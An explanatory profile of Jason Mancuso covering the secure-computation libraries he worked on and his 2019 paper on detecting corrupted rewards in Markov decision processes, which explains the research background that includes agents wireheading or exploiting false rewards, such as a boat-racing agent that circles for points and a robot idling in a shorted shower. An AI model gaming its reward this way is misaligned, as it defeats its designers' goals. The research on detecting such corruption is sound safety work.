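# Jason Mancuso: Work on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning and on Corrupted Rewards

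## Who is Jason Mancuso, and what is documented about his career?

Jason Mancuso is a machine learning engineer whose documented work is mostly in privacy-preserving machine learning, which means training or using a model without exposing the data or the model to the other parties involved. He contributed to three open-source libraries for this purpose (PySyft, TF Encrypted and Moose) and worked at Dropout Labs, a start-up later renamed Cape Privacy. In AI safety he is known for *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), a paper about agents that learn from false rewards. He wrote it with Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh. The four are listed as equal authors, with Mancuso first.

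### The two fields

A machine learning model learns from examples, and the most useful examples are often records that their holders may not share, such as patient files or bank transactions. If several hospitals pool their medical images on one computer to train a model, whoever runs that computer can see them all. *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) combined three methods for cases like this. Federated learning trains the model where the images are stored, so they don't have to leave each hospital. Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. It can also hide the model, which matters when the model is a trade secret. Even with both methods, an attacker who has only the finished model can sometimes extract facts about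 the examples used to train it. Differential privacy addresses this by adding a measured amount of random noise during training, which obscures what any one record contributed.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Supervised learning, where the examples come with the right answers, also fits this model. Mancuso and colleagues describe it as the special case in which the action is to pick a label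 and the reward is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise.

This kind of learning depends on the reward being correct. For example, a robot learning to park at its charger might get a higher reward when a sensor reports that the charger is nearer. If the sensor mistakes one corner of the room for the charger, the robot will learn to sit in that corner and still score highly. The 2019 paper is about such errors.

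### From Cleveland to Cape Privacy

Most of what is on record about Mancuso's earlier work comes from two speaker biographies. PyCon's *Jason Mancuso*, published for the 2023 Python programmers' conference, says that he was a data scientist before he turned to privacy, and that he took part in bioinformatics research at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital and research centre in Ohio. O'Reilly's *Jason Mancuso* (2019), from a conference on Google's TensorFlow software, goes much further, saying that his work with the Clinic "established a state-of-the-art blood test classification" and showed that machine learning can "virtually eliminate" malpractice due to contaminated blood samples. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, and this one cites no study. It is credible that he did research with the Clinic, but the claim about malpractice would need a paper to support it. Neither biography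 dates the work.

O'Reilly also says he founded Cleveland AI and is an active member of the AI Village, an AI security group at the large hacker convention DEF CON. A Cleveland AI MeetUp started in 2017 and merged with an older big-data group in November 2024 to form the Cleveland AI & Data MeetUp. This is probably the same Cleveland AI, although the merged group's short history doesn't include the founder's name.

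Mancuso's career is better documented from October 2018, when Dahl, Mancuso and colleagues (2018) introduced TF Encrypted in *Private Machine Learning in TensorFlow using Secure Computation*. TF Encrypted is a library that runs secure multi-party computation inside TensorFlow. They wanted people from either cryptography or machine learning to be able to use it without also becoming experts in distributed systems. Mancuso is the second of eight authors, all of whom gave Dropout Labs as their affiliation. The others are Morten Dahl, Yann Dupis, Ben DeCoste, Morgan Giraud, Ian Livingstone, Justin Patriquin and Gavin Uhma.

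The PySyft paper by Ryffel and colleagues followed in November. PySyft brings the privacy methods described above to PyTorch, the other widely used machine learning framework. Mancuso is the fifth of seven authors, and Dahl is the third. Mancuso gave an email address and his membership of OpenMined, the open-source community that develops PySyft, but no employer. The acknowledgements list 117 contributors to the library, including Dupis, Mancuso's colleague at Dropout Labs. The programme of a 2018 privacy workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, lists the paper under *Spotlight talks*.

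Within two months, Mancuso had put his name to two libraries that could have been seen as competitors. Dahl and colleagues cite PySyft as concurrent work with a "somewhat similar approach". A year later, Mancuso and Dupis (2019) called the two libraries complementary in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with TensorFlow*, the abstract of a tutorial they taught at TensorFlow World on 29 October 2019. Developers at the tutorial could practise training models on data they could not see and getting encrypted predictions from a model in the cloud. By then, PySyft also had a version for TensorFlow. Mancuso still worked at Dropout Labs, where his title was research scientist.

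A VentureBeat report on the firm's funding uses its new name, Cape Privacy. Uhma had founded the company in 2018, after co-founding GoInstant, a start-up that Salesforce bought in 2012. By the time of the report, Cape Privacy had raised $5.06 million, including $2.11 million in seed money from 2018. It was based in New York and had 14 employees, so the eight people who wrote the TF Encrypted paper had probably made up a large part of the early firm.

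Cape Privacy developed software for companies whose data scientists, lawyers and compliance staff have to agree on who may see which data. Much of it was built on TF Encrypted, which remained a free library with outside contributors. Uhma's favourite examples were hospitals using a cloud service to read encrypted retinal scans, and banks jointly training a better fraud detector than any of them could alone. Several competitors, including Intel, were pursuing homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation directly on encrypted data. VentureBeat reported that libraries for that method ran at no more than a tenth of the speed of conventional models. Cape Privacy had not yet started its paid pilots at the time of the report, so its funding shows investor interest but is little evidence of customer demand.

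By 2023 Cape Privacy had turned to language models and was advertising CapeChat, a service built on OpenAI's ChatGPT interface that encrypts a user's documents and redacts sensitive data in them. Mancuso, now a research engineer there, gave a talk at PyCon called "The ChatGPT Privacy Tango" in a slot that the company sponsored. According to his PyCon biography, he had also worked on the library Moose, and had maintained and made "foundational contributions" to all three libraries. His recent interests were cryptography, the programming language Rust, and compilers for privacy and machine learning.

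The dated record of his employment ends there. Later that year, on 27 June, Cape Privacy archived the code for its tutorial *TensorFlow World* (2019), making it read-only. Firms often archive old teaching material, so this is poor evidence that Cape Privacy closed or that Mancuso left.

### The second AI Safety Camp

Mancuso came to the problem of corrupted rewards outside his job, through AI Safety Camp, a series of short research programmes for people who want to enter AI safety. The second camp invited "aspiring AI safety and strategy researchers" to Prague for 4–14 October 2018, free of charge. Participants were to prepare for seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people, then spend the ten days together, with each group aiming to produce a research paper, a substantial blog post or a code repository. The suggested topics included wireheading, in which an agent obtains reward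 by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Mancuso and colleagues include wireheading among the failures covered by their model of corrupted rewards. The camp took place in the same month as the TF Encrypted paper, so Mancuso was working on privacy and safety at the same time.

AI Safety Camp lists Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh as the "Corrupt Reward MDPs" team in its record of results. Corrupt reward MDPs are Markov decision processes in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward in some states. The team produced two of the nine results listed for the eight teams in that edition of the camp. One is a paper, and the other is safe-grid-agents, a public software repository under the account name jvmancuso.

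An anonymous AI Safety Camp feedback form, filled in by 21 people, gives some idea of the working conditions. The form does not specify which camp it covers, but respondents mention Prague, a ten-day stay and an earlier "first camp", which fits October 2018 well. On average, they rated the ten days together 4.48 out of 5 and the online preparation 3.33. Several wanted more structure or guidance in the preparation weeks, and one complained that it was hard to do mathematics over the internet. Most thought four was the ideal team size. One respondent warned that a camp of this length produces results fit to present but not to publish. The answers are not linked to teams, so they describe the camp in general, not Mancuso's group specifically.

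His group later published a paper, dated 30 June 2019, eight and a half months after the camp was due to end. In the acknowledgements, the four authors thank the organisers of the camp, "during which a significant portion of this work was completed". A good deal of the work may also have been done afterwards, but the paper gives no breakdown.

Mancuso gave his affiliation as Dropout Labs. His co-authors Lindner and Singh gave theirs as the university ETH Zürich and the company Terrafuse, and Kisielewski signed as an independent researcher. The paper does not mention Dropout Labs anywhere else, including as a source of support in the acknowledgements.

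Mancuso and his colleagues, a team of newcomers, thank Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt for feedback and discussions, and Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for comments on early proposals. Krakovna and Everitt were two of the four researchers who introduced the corrupt reward MDP in 2017, so they knew the model well. Leike had co-written a well-known paper that year on learning rewards from human preferences, one of the methods to which the team hoped its own model would apply. The acknowledgements are evidence that these five researchers gave advice, but they don't show that any of them agreed with the paper's conclusions.

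The team presented the paper that August in Macao, at a two-day workshop on AI safety held alongside IJCAI, a long-established international AI conference. Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, give the dates as 11–12 August and list the safety of reinforcement learning as the theme of one of four sessions. According to AI Safety Camp, Mancuso's team had a place in one of the sessions, while a team from the third camp showed a poster. Workshop papers generally face a lighter review than main-conference papers, so acceptance is modest evidence of quality.

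### His public statements

Mancuso's views on privacy and AI risk are recorded only in joint papers, an abstract he wrote with Dupis, and third-person biographies. The clearest passage on privacy is in the abstract, where Mancuso and Dupis argue that many of the most valuable uses of machine learning, in healthcare, transport and social life, "are blocked as they require access to sensitive data". They present privacy as a way to get more use out of data. They don't discuss it as a right, but an abstract meant to attract software developers is unlikely to give their full views.

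Less is documented about Mancuso and AI risk. O'Reilly's biography says that he had worked on "safe reinforcement learning, secure and verifiable agent auditing, and neural network robustness". The 2019 paper, which he wrote with Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh, accounts for the first item. The second suggests an attempt to combine his two fields, perhaps by checking an agent's behaviour without exposing the agent, but the biography lists no publication for it. The 2019 paper bases its argument entirely on technical failures: wireheading, harmful side effects, agents that avoid supervision, and sensors that malfunction. It treats the detection of wrong rewards as an open research problem and makes no forecast about advanced AI or catastrophe. These texts do not show whether Mancuso holds stronger opinions on those subjects.

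## How do the libraries he worked on compute with hidden data?

TF Encrypted, PySyft and Moose can all run calculations on numbers that the computers doing the work cannot read. They do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. For example, to share the number 7 between two servers, its owner could pick 20 at random, send it to one server and send −13 to the other. Real systems draw the random part from a huge range of integers and let sums wrap around at the end of the range, like hours on a clock, so that neither part alone gives any clue to the number.

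The servers can add shared numbers without contacting each other. If they also hold 5 as −6 and 11, the first adds 20 and −6 to get 14, the second adds −13 and 11 to get −2, and these results are shares of 12. Multiplying shared numbers takes much more work.

### Why TF Encrypted runs inside TensorFlow

Free software for secure multi-party computation already existed in 2018, but Dahl, Mancuso and their colleagues thought it poorly suited to machine learning. Users might have to build basic parts of a model themselves, and they had only general-purpose debuggers. Newer protocols designed for machine learning had no public code, as far as the team knew, so the team wrote the cryptography as ordinary TensorFlow operations.

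In 2018, a TensorFlow program first set out all its operations in a graph and then ran the graph. The programmer could assign any operation to a particular machine, which suits secure computation because some values must never leave the machine that holds them. TensorFlow handled the networking. Having the whole graph in advance also let it rearrange the work, and the team noticed that it often grouped the large transfers of random numbers at the start of a run. Users could mix private and ordinary steps in one program and inspect it in TensorBoard, TensorFlow's tool for visualising models.

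### Multiplying two hidden numbers

The 2018 paper uses a variant of SPDZ, a protocol that Ivan Damgård and colleagues published in 2012. Two servers, here server 0 and server 1, each hold one share of every private number. A third server supplies random numbers, called masks, but never sees the data.

Suppose servers 0 and 1 hold shares of x = 7 and y = 5 and need shares of the product. The third server picks a mask of 3 for x and 9 for y. It splits the 3 into 1 for server 0 and 2 for server 1, and the 9 into 4 and 5. It also multiplies the masks and splits the result, 27, into 10 and 17.

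Each server then subtracts its share of the mask from its share of the data and sends the result to the other. With the shares of 7 used above, server 0 sends 20 − 1 = 19 and server 1 sends −13 − 2 = −15. These add up to 4, the difference between x and its mask. The same steps give a difference of −4 for y. Neither server has a whole mask, so neither can work out anything about 7 or 5 from these differences.

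The rest is school algebra. If x is a public difference α plus a mask a, and y is a public difference β plus a mask b, then

xy = (α + a)(β + b) = αβ + αb + aβ + ab

Both servers know α and β and hold shares of a, b and ab, so each can compute its part of the answer alone. Only server 1 adds αβ, because the total would include it twice if both servers did.

- Server 0: (4 × 4) + (1 × −4) + 10 = 22
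- Server 1: (4 × −4) + (4 × 5) + (2 × −4) + 17 = 13

The two results sum to 35, which is 7 × 5, although neither server has seen 7, 5 or 35.

A neural network needs many multiplications, so the library works on whole tensors (arrays of numbers). The third server can supply the masks for an entire matrix multiplication, and the other two need to mask each tensor only once, however often they use it. The masks don't depend on the data, so the third server can prepare them beforehand.

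### From whole numbers to neural networks

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, but neural networks use fractions, so TF Encrypted uses fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a fixed factor and treats the result as an integer. With a factor of 1,000, for example, 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.25 becomes 2,250. Their product is 3,375,000, which contains the factor twice, so the servers have to divide by 1,000 to get 3,375, which represents 3.375. Dividing a hidden number is difficult, and the library offers both a more reliable method that requires a round of messages and a quicker one that needs no messages but fails with a small probability. It also offers two integer formats, int64 for speed and int100 for precision.

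Activation functions, the steps between layers that let a network learn more than straight-line relationships, are harder to compute with hidden data. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, but checking whether a hidden number is negative is slow. Dahl and colleagues instead used a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. They fitted it to ReLU between −3 and 3, and found TensorBoard invaluable for choosing that range, since a polynomial can be far off outside it. They also left the last step, which turns the network's raw scores into a choice of digit, unencrypted. Whoever carries out that step sees all ten scores, which reveal a little more than the chosen digit.

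Privacy depends on having three separate server operators who won't collude. The protocol assumes that all three servers follow their instructions, though they may analyze whatever they receive, and that at most one is corrupt. If servers 0 and 1 pool their shares, they can read everything. The third server can do the same with help from either of them, since it has the masks and they have the differences. The protocol also isn't guaranteed to detect a server that sends false numbers.

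### The 2018 benchmark

The team tested three small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained the networks on unencrypted images and then made private predictions, which hid both the image and the model. Network A has three fully connected layers. Networks B and C also have convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, and C is the largest. The servers were powerful machines in the same Google Cloud region, so messages between them travelled only a short distance. The times below are averages over 100 predictions.

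| Network | Time, int64 | Time, int100 | Accuracy, unencrypted | Accuracy, int64 | Accuracy, int100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 ms | 138 ms | 97.35% | 97.18% | 97.26% |
| B | 126 ms | 189 ms | 99.26% | 99.00% | 98.93% |
| C | 124 ms | 211 ms | 99.44% | 99.41% | 98.54% |

Processing images in batches greatly reduced the time per image. Network C needed 541 ms for 100 images, or about 5 ms each. The times for single images varied widely, with a deviation of 115 ms for network B. The paper gives no times for the same networks without encryption, so it doesn't show how much encryption slowed them down.

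Dahl and colleagues call the accuracy "almost identical" in both formats, which is fair for int64 but not for network C with int100. There, accuracy fell from 99.44% to 98.54%, which means 146 mistakes instead of 56 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Oddly, the more precise format did worse even though its output probabilities were closer on average to those of the unencrypted network, and the paper doesn't explain why. The team also conjectured that their approach would scale to larger models, but left the testing for a fuller version of the paper.

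### PySyft

Ryffel and colleagues attached a chain of objects to each PyTorch tensor so that users could apply PySyft's three privacy methods through ordinary PyTorch commands. Each object represents either a change to the data or the data's location. When the user gives a command, PySyft passes it down the chain, and each object handles it in its own way.

When a user sends a tensor to another computer, the user keeps an empty tensor with a pointer that records who has the data and where. Commands then go to the other computer, and the data stays there until the user asks for it back. Federated learning follows almost directly from this. For secure computation, one link in the chain converts fractions to fixed-point numbers and another tracks the shares, again using SPDZ. For differential privacy, each remote computer limits the size of its corrections to the model and adds noise before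 sending them.

The tests used two small datasets, Boston Housing and Pima Indian Diabetes, which has 768 rows. Training a network on the housing data took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft with simulated workers on one machine, 46 times as long. The authors acknowledge this overhead and say they had not yet worked on efficiency. None of the timed settings is labelled as using secure computation, so the delay probably came from handling the chains in Python, and cryptography would add to it.

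Differential privacy also reduced accuracy. On the diabetes data, accuracy fell from 70.3% without it to 67.1% under the weakest privacy setting tested and 60.6% under the strongest. Ryffel and colleagues describe PySyft as the first reliable, general framework for private deep learning, but two small datasets are weak evidence of reliability. This version also could not check whether participants behaved honestly.

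### Moose

Moose is newer, with a repository dating from April 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Moose*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The developers write in the project's own introduction, TF Encrypted's *Moose*, that they created it at Cape Privacy. Moose has its own compiler and runtime, written mostly in Rust, and users describe their calculations in Python.

Every operation in Moose has a "placement", which is either a real machine or a virtual one. In the introductory example, Alice and Bob each supply a list of numbers, a virtual machine made up of Alice, Bob and Carole adds the lists, and Carole gets the total. A PyMoose tutorial explains that the compiler has to turn each virtual operation into steps for real machines.

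Moose uses replicated secret sharing, which splits each number into three parts and gives each party two of them. A party can't reconstruct the number from its two parts, but any two parties can do so together. Together the parties hold every combination of parts needed for a multiplication, so they don't need a separate supplier of masks. The developers call Moose "production ready" but say it supports only simpler machine learning models. Their introduction contains no benchmarks to support the "production ready" claim.

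### How later frameworks compared themselves

Microsoft and Facebook soon had frameworks of their own. In *CRYPTFLOW* (2019), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft presented a compiler that turns existing TensorFlow prediction code into secure protocols. They objected that PySyft and TF Encrypted made developers rewrite their networks in a dialect of PyTorch or TensorFlow. To their knowledge, nobody had tested either library on ImageNet, a collection of photographs far more demanding than MNIST. CrypTFlow could classify an ImageNet picture with the network ResNet50 in 25.9 seconds, or in 75.4 seconds with protection against participants who cheat. Kumar and colleagues compared CrypTFlow with TF Encrypted on convenience and scale, but they didn't time TF Encrypted.

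TF Encrypted later caught up on both points. The changelog kept by Safety, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities, lists automatic conversion of ordinary TensorFlow models, tested with ResNet50. The developers report on the TF Encrypted project page that this network takes 19.1 seconds per image, and they claim to be faster than CrypTFlow. However, their machines had different processors and a 40-gigabit connection, with about 13 times the bandwidth available to Kumar and colleagues, so the lead may come from the hardware. Over a slower, long-distance connection, the time rose to 84.3 seconds.

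The same page compares how fast TF Encrypted and MP-SPDZ, another secure-computation library, train small neural networks. MP-SPDZ was faster in every test on the fast connection, and TF Encrypted was faster in every test on the slow one. In one case, MP-SPDZ took 1.2 seconds per batch on the fast connection and TF Encrypted took 8.2, while on the slow connection MP-SPDZ took 91.3 seconds and TF Encrypted took 27.1.

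In *CRYPTEN*, Knott, Sengupta and colleagues at Facebook (2021) brought secure computation to PyTorch, with support for graphics processors. They don't compare CrypTen with TF Encrypted or include TF Encrypted in their table of rival frameworks. They report that CrypTen was 11 to 18 times faster than PySyft on MNIST and about three times faster than TF-Trusted. TF-Trusted is a different Cape Privacy tool from TF Encrypted. It runs a model on unencrypted data inside a protected area of an Intel chip and doesn't use secret sharing.

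Those figures come from *A Systematic Comparison of Encrypted Machine Learning Solutions for Image Classification* (2020), by Haralampieva, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach. They also tested a deeper network that detects malaria in cell images, and the libraries ranked differently on speed. PySyft took 8.26 seconds per image, CrypTen 0.25 and TF-Trusted 0.14, although TF-Trusted ran on a different machine. Plain PyTorch took about a thousandth of a second, and a library based on homomorphic encryption took 549 seconds.

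CrypTen runs each command immediately, without building a graph first, and TF Encrypted later adopted this approach. TF Encrypted's developers rewrote it for TensorFlow 2 because they said the original TensorFlow was hard to use, had very few users left and no longer had maintainers. They kept graphs as an option for speed. The library had inherited TensorFlow's problems as well as its strengths, including networking code that may not withstand malicious users. The developers still describe TF Encrypted as experimental and not intended for production.

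### Who built the libraries, and who maintains them

TF Encrypted started as a side project. Its first public release came on 18 September 2018, according to its package record, a month before the paper. In *Growing TF Encrypted*, Dahl (2019) announced that the library was becoming an independent community project. From then on, its official author was "The TF Encrypted Authors", the history of code changes recorded each person's contributions, and Dahl kept the final say.

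The protocols and benchmark results are team achievements, and Mancuso's own part is harder to identify. The project's reading list credits Dahl alone with the article on the original motivation and implementation, so the founding idea was probably Dahl's. It credits Dahl and Mancuso together with a post on making an existing TensorFlow model private. Mancuso is also one of four people Dahl thanks for help with the 2019 announcement. Neither 2018 paper lists what each author did, though the PySyft acknowledgements credit several other contributors with particular features, such as Parsa Alamzadeh with fixed-precision numbers. The introduction to Moose names no individuals, so the evidence that Mancuso worked on it is his PyCon biography.

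Other organisations, including Alibaba and OpenMined, also contributed to TF Encrypted, and a winning entry in a 2019 genomic privacy competition used it. Development has since slowed. TF Encrypted had received 573 code changes from 31 people, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tf-encrypted*, but by October 2025 its latest release was more than two years old. The package still had about 1,000 downloads a month. When Ecosyste.ms checked Moose that month, the library had 110 open issues and had received no code changes since March 2024. OpenMined kept developing PySyft, and the notes for version 0.9.1 on SourceForge list changes by several people, including Andrew Trask, the second author of the 2018 paper.

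Little recent work shows how researchers now regard these libraries. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024; posted May 2025) lists TF Encrypted among five prominent libraries. Its account needs some caution, because its example of secret sharing is Shamir's scheme, whereas the 2018 paper used the additive shares described above. It also describes CrypTen as using homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, but the protocol that Knott and colleagues set out includes neither.

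By August 2026, secure multi-party computation was in production for a simpler task than running neural networks. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes a measurement service in which two servers add up secret-shared reports from many users and reveal only a total, such as a count or a histogram. The servers also reject malformed reports without reading them, a check that the 2018 version of TF Encrypted lacked. Divvi Up says that practical barriers, rather than the cryptography, kept the technique out of production for so long.

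## How does the 2019 paper detect corrupted rewards?

Mancuso and colleagues look for states whose observed reward doesn't fit the rewards of the states around them. For example, a reading of 11 next to a 6 and a 7 is probably false. Their paper gives conditions under which this check finds every false reward and never flags a true one. Some conditions are necessary because the 2017 paper that introduced the problem proved that no agent can solve it in general.

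### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, wanted a single model for the many ways in which rewards go wrong. In one of their examples, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reward just for standing there. Another comes from a real experiment with a boat-racing game, where the agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The other members of the team were Laurent Orseau, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg. (In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues list only four authors and credit Hutter in a footnote.)

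Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a function that turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes. In the shower, this function returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Mancuso and colleagues write the same model more simply, with R(s) for the true reward of a state s and C(s) for the observed one. A state is corrupt if the two differ, and otherwise sound. The agent sees only C, but its regret is the amount of true reward, R, that it loses by not following the best policy.

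In a CRMDP, a corrupt state gives the same false reward at every visit, so the agent learns nothing new about the reward by returning. This makes corruption harder to deal with than random error. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) instead assumes that an adversary has a fixed chance of being able to replace each reward. If that chance is small, most rewards from any state are genuine, so repeated visits help.

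### Why no agent can solve the general problem

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any true rewards and any corruption are possible. Everitt and colleagues pair every environment with a mirror image in which a state with true reward R has true reward 1 − R. They adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. The worst-case regret of every policy is therefore at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have.

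Being suspicious of high rewards doesn't help, because a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead may be in a world where the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is real.

Skalse and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. If the set of possible policies is broad enough, any substitute reward that an agent cannot exploit at the expense of the true reward is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Here too, a positive result needs some restriction on the problem. If the set of policies is finite, useful imperfect substitutes do exist under a mild condition.

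Limiting the number of corrupt states, the obvious restriction, does not guarantee that an agent will do well. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the designers had made some states safe, that at most q of the others were corrupt, that the agent could move around freely, and that high rewards were common. Even then, they constructed cases with only two corrupt states where an ordinary reinforcement learning agent had close to the worst possible regret, as did an agent that treated observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones. Both agents could learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing they saw elsewhere could contradict a false reading.

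### The two remedies from 2017

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is richer data, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile, or learn from stories about what people value. If the agent can observe a state's reward from a safe state, it can trust that observation. Otherwise, if at most q states are corrupt, it needs observations from more than 2q states. With at most two corrupt states, for example, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be right and a majority vote will identify the true reward.

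This remedy also depends on the agent drawing the right conclusion from the data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested language models on a game with two buttons, one of which pays, and a scorekeeper who reports the results. After four rounds, the buttons may have swapped, or the scorekeeper may have started to report the opposite of every result. A model can't tell which happened from the reports alone, so Nik Khah added one verified result beside the scorekeeper's report for the same round. Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It got those same games right every time when the prompt stated the answer. The models were fairly old by 2026 and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models.

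The second remedy is randomised choice, or quantilisation. The agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If corrupt states are rare and good states are common, it will probably pick a good one. Under the favourable assumptions above, with 0.1% of states corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

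Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with one false cell, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four goal cells worth 0.9 each, the standard method, Q-learning, earned an average true reward of 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the false cell. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, though individual runs varied widely. With only one goal cell, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

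### What makes corruption "spiky"

Mancuso and colleagues added a distance d(s, s′) between any two states. Two states violate the Lipschitz condition if their rewards differ by more than the distance between them. On a grid, they used Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one cell to the other. Their method needed neither extra observations nor random choice.

A Spiky CRMDP meets three requirements:

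- **True rewards change gradually.** For any two states, |R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).
- **Every corrupt state clashes with a sound one.** For each corrupt state s there is a sound state s′ with |C(s) − C(s′)| > d(s, s′).
- **Corrupt states have the most violations.** If s is sound and s′ is corrupt, then V(s) < V(s′), where V measures how badly a state's observed reward violates the Lipschitz condition.

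Everitt and colleagues considered but rejected the assumption that false rewards are always close to the true ones, because it fails in all their examples, where worthless states can show very high rewards. The Spiky conditions suit such cases better, since a false reward has to differ enough from the rewards around it to be noticed.

The paper offers two versions of V. One is a count of the states with which s violates the condition:

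N(s) = number of states s′ with |C(s) − C(s′)| > d(s, s′)

The other adds up the sizes of the violations:

T(s) = sum over all s′ of max(0, |C(s) − C(s′)| − d(s, s′))

The printed formula for the total has "min", but this must be a slip, because the accompanying description requires "max". Suppose two adjacent cells show rewards of 11 and 7. The rewards differ by 4 and the cells are a distance of 1 apart, so the violation has size 3. With "max" it adds 3 to the total, but with "min" it would add nothing. Unlike the count, the total gives more weight to larger violations.

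### How Algorithm 1 finds the corrupt states

Algorithm 1 takes the observed rewards and the distances, and works as follows:

1. Calculate V for every state.
2. Sort the states from the most violations to the fewest.
3. Take the first state on the list. If it violates the Lipschitz condition with any state still on the list, mark it corrupt and remove it.
4. Repeat with the next state, and stop at the first one that has no violation with the states left.

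In a Spiky CRMDP, the corrupt states come first because they have the most violations. Each one clashes with at least one sound state, and all the sound states are still on the list, so the algorithm marks it. Once the corrupt states are gone, only sound states remain. Their observed rewards are their true rewards, which change gradually, so the next state has no violations and the algorithm stops. It has therefore marked all the corrupt states and no others, which is the paper's first proposition.

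This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the Spiky conditions rule out the mirror images. Algorithm 1 uses only what the agent can observe, so if an environment and its mirror image were both Spiky, the algorithm would mark the same states in each. The unmarked states would then have to be worth both R and 1 − R. This is possible only if they are all worth exactly one half.

One of the paper's two test environments is a small grid called Corners. Its top-right cell shows a reward of 11 but is really worth 6. The two cells next to it are worth 7 and 6, so its observed reward differs from theirs by 4 and 5 over a distance of 1. The top-right cell violates the condition with 8 cells in the grid, if the start cell is worth 6. No sound cell has more than 2 violations. The top-right cell therefore comes before every sound cell in the sorted list, and the algorithm marks it.

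### What the agent can do about a corrupt state

Finding a false reward doesn't reveal the true one, but the sound states narrow it down. Since true rewards change gradually, any sound state s′ puts limits on a corrupt state s:

R(s′) − d(s, s′) ≤ R(s) ≤ R(s′) + d(s, s′)

In Corners, the top-right cell must be worth at least 6 because one neighbour is worth 7, and at most 7 because another is worth 6. The agent can therefore discard the reading of 11 and knows the true reward to within 1.

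Proposition 2 bounds the regret that remains. A short way to derive such a bound is to replace each corrupt reward with its lower limit and let the agent find the best policy for the new rewards. These never overstate what a policy really earns. They may understate it, but only for policies that visit corrupt states. The agent can therefore pass over the truly best policy only because the lower limits make that policy look worse than it is, and so

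regret ≤ sum over corrupt states of (expected visits by the best policy) × (upper limit − lower limit)

If the best policy spent ten steps in the top-right cell of Corners, for example, the agent could lose at most 10 × (7 − 6) = 10.

Mancuso and colleagues call their bound "not particularly useful as a theoretical result". The calculation above suggests this is because the bound's size depends on the layout of the environment. If the nearest sound state is 50 steps from a corrupt one, the bound's limits are 100 apart, which may exclude nothing. The bound is more useful to someone who has a specific environment and can put in the numbers.

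Proposition 3 is stronger. If at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, the agent can find an optimal policy. The number of visits in the calculation above is then zero, so the regret is also zero. The agent may settle on a different policy from the one that avoids the corrupt states, but it will earn just as much.

This assumption is harder to meet when actions have random outcomes. If every action has only one possible outcome, the best route just has to avoid the corrupt states. If outcomes are random, an optimal policy must have no chance of entering one. For example, a robot might slip into the cell on its right on 5% of its moves. If its best route includes one step with a corrupt cell on the right, it has a 5% chance of landing there, and Proposition 3 no longer applies. If the robot can slip in any direction and never stops moving, it will eventually reach every cell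 on a connected grid, so the assumption fails if even one cell is corrupt.

The damage may still be small. In the example with a single risky step, if the limits on the corrupt cell are 1 apart and the robot leaves the cell immediately, the expected loss is at most 0.05. Many realistic environments have some randomness of this kind, so the weaker regret bound probably covers more of them than the optimal-policy guarantee does.

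### Checking for corruption during training

Algorithm 1 needs the observed reward of every state before it starts, but an agent in training discovers states one at a time. Algorithm 2 is an online version that checks for corruption while the agent learns and corrects the rewards the agent learns from. It works with any common learning method because it changes only the rewards.

The online version needs a stronger condition than the environment as a whole being Spiky. The same requirements have to hold among the states the agent can compare at the time. Suppose an agent in Corners has seen only the top-right cell, showing 11, and the neighbour worth 7. Each violates the condition once, by the same amount, so the agent can't tell which is false. Once it also sees the neighbour worth 6, the top-right cell has two violations and the others have one each, so it can tell that the top-right reward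 is false.

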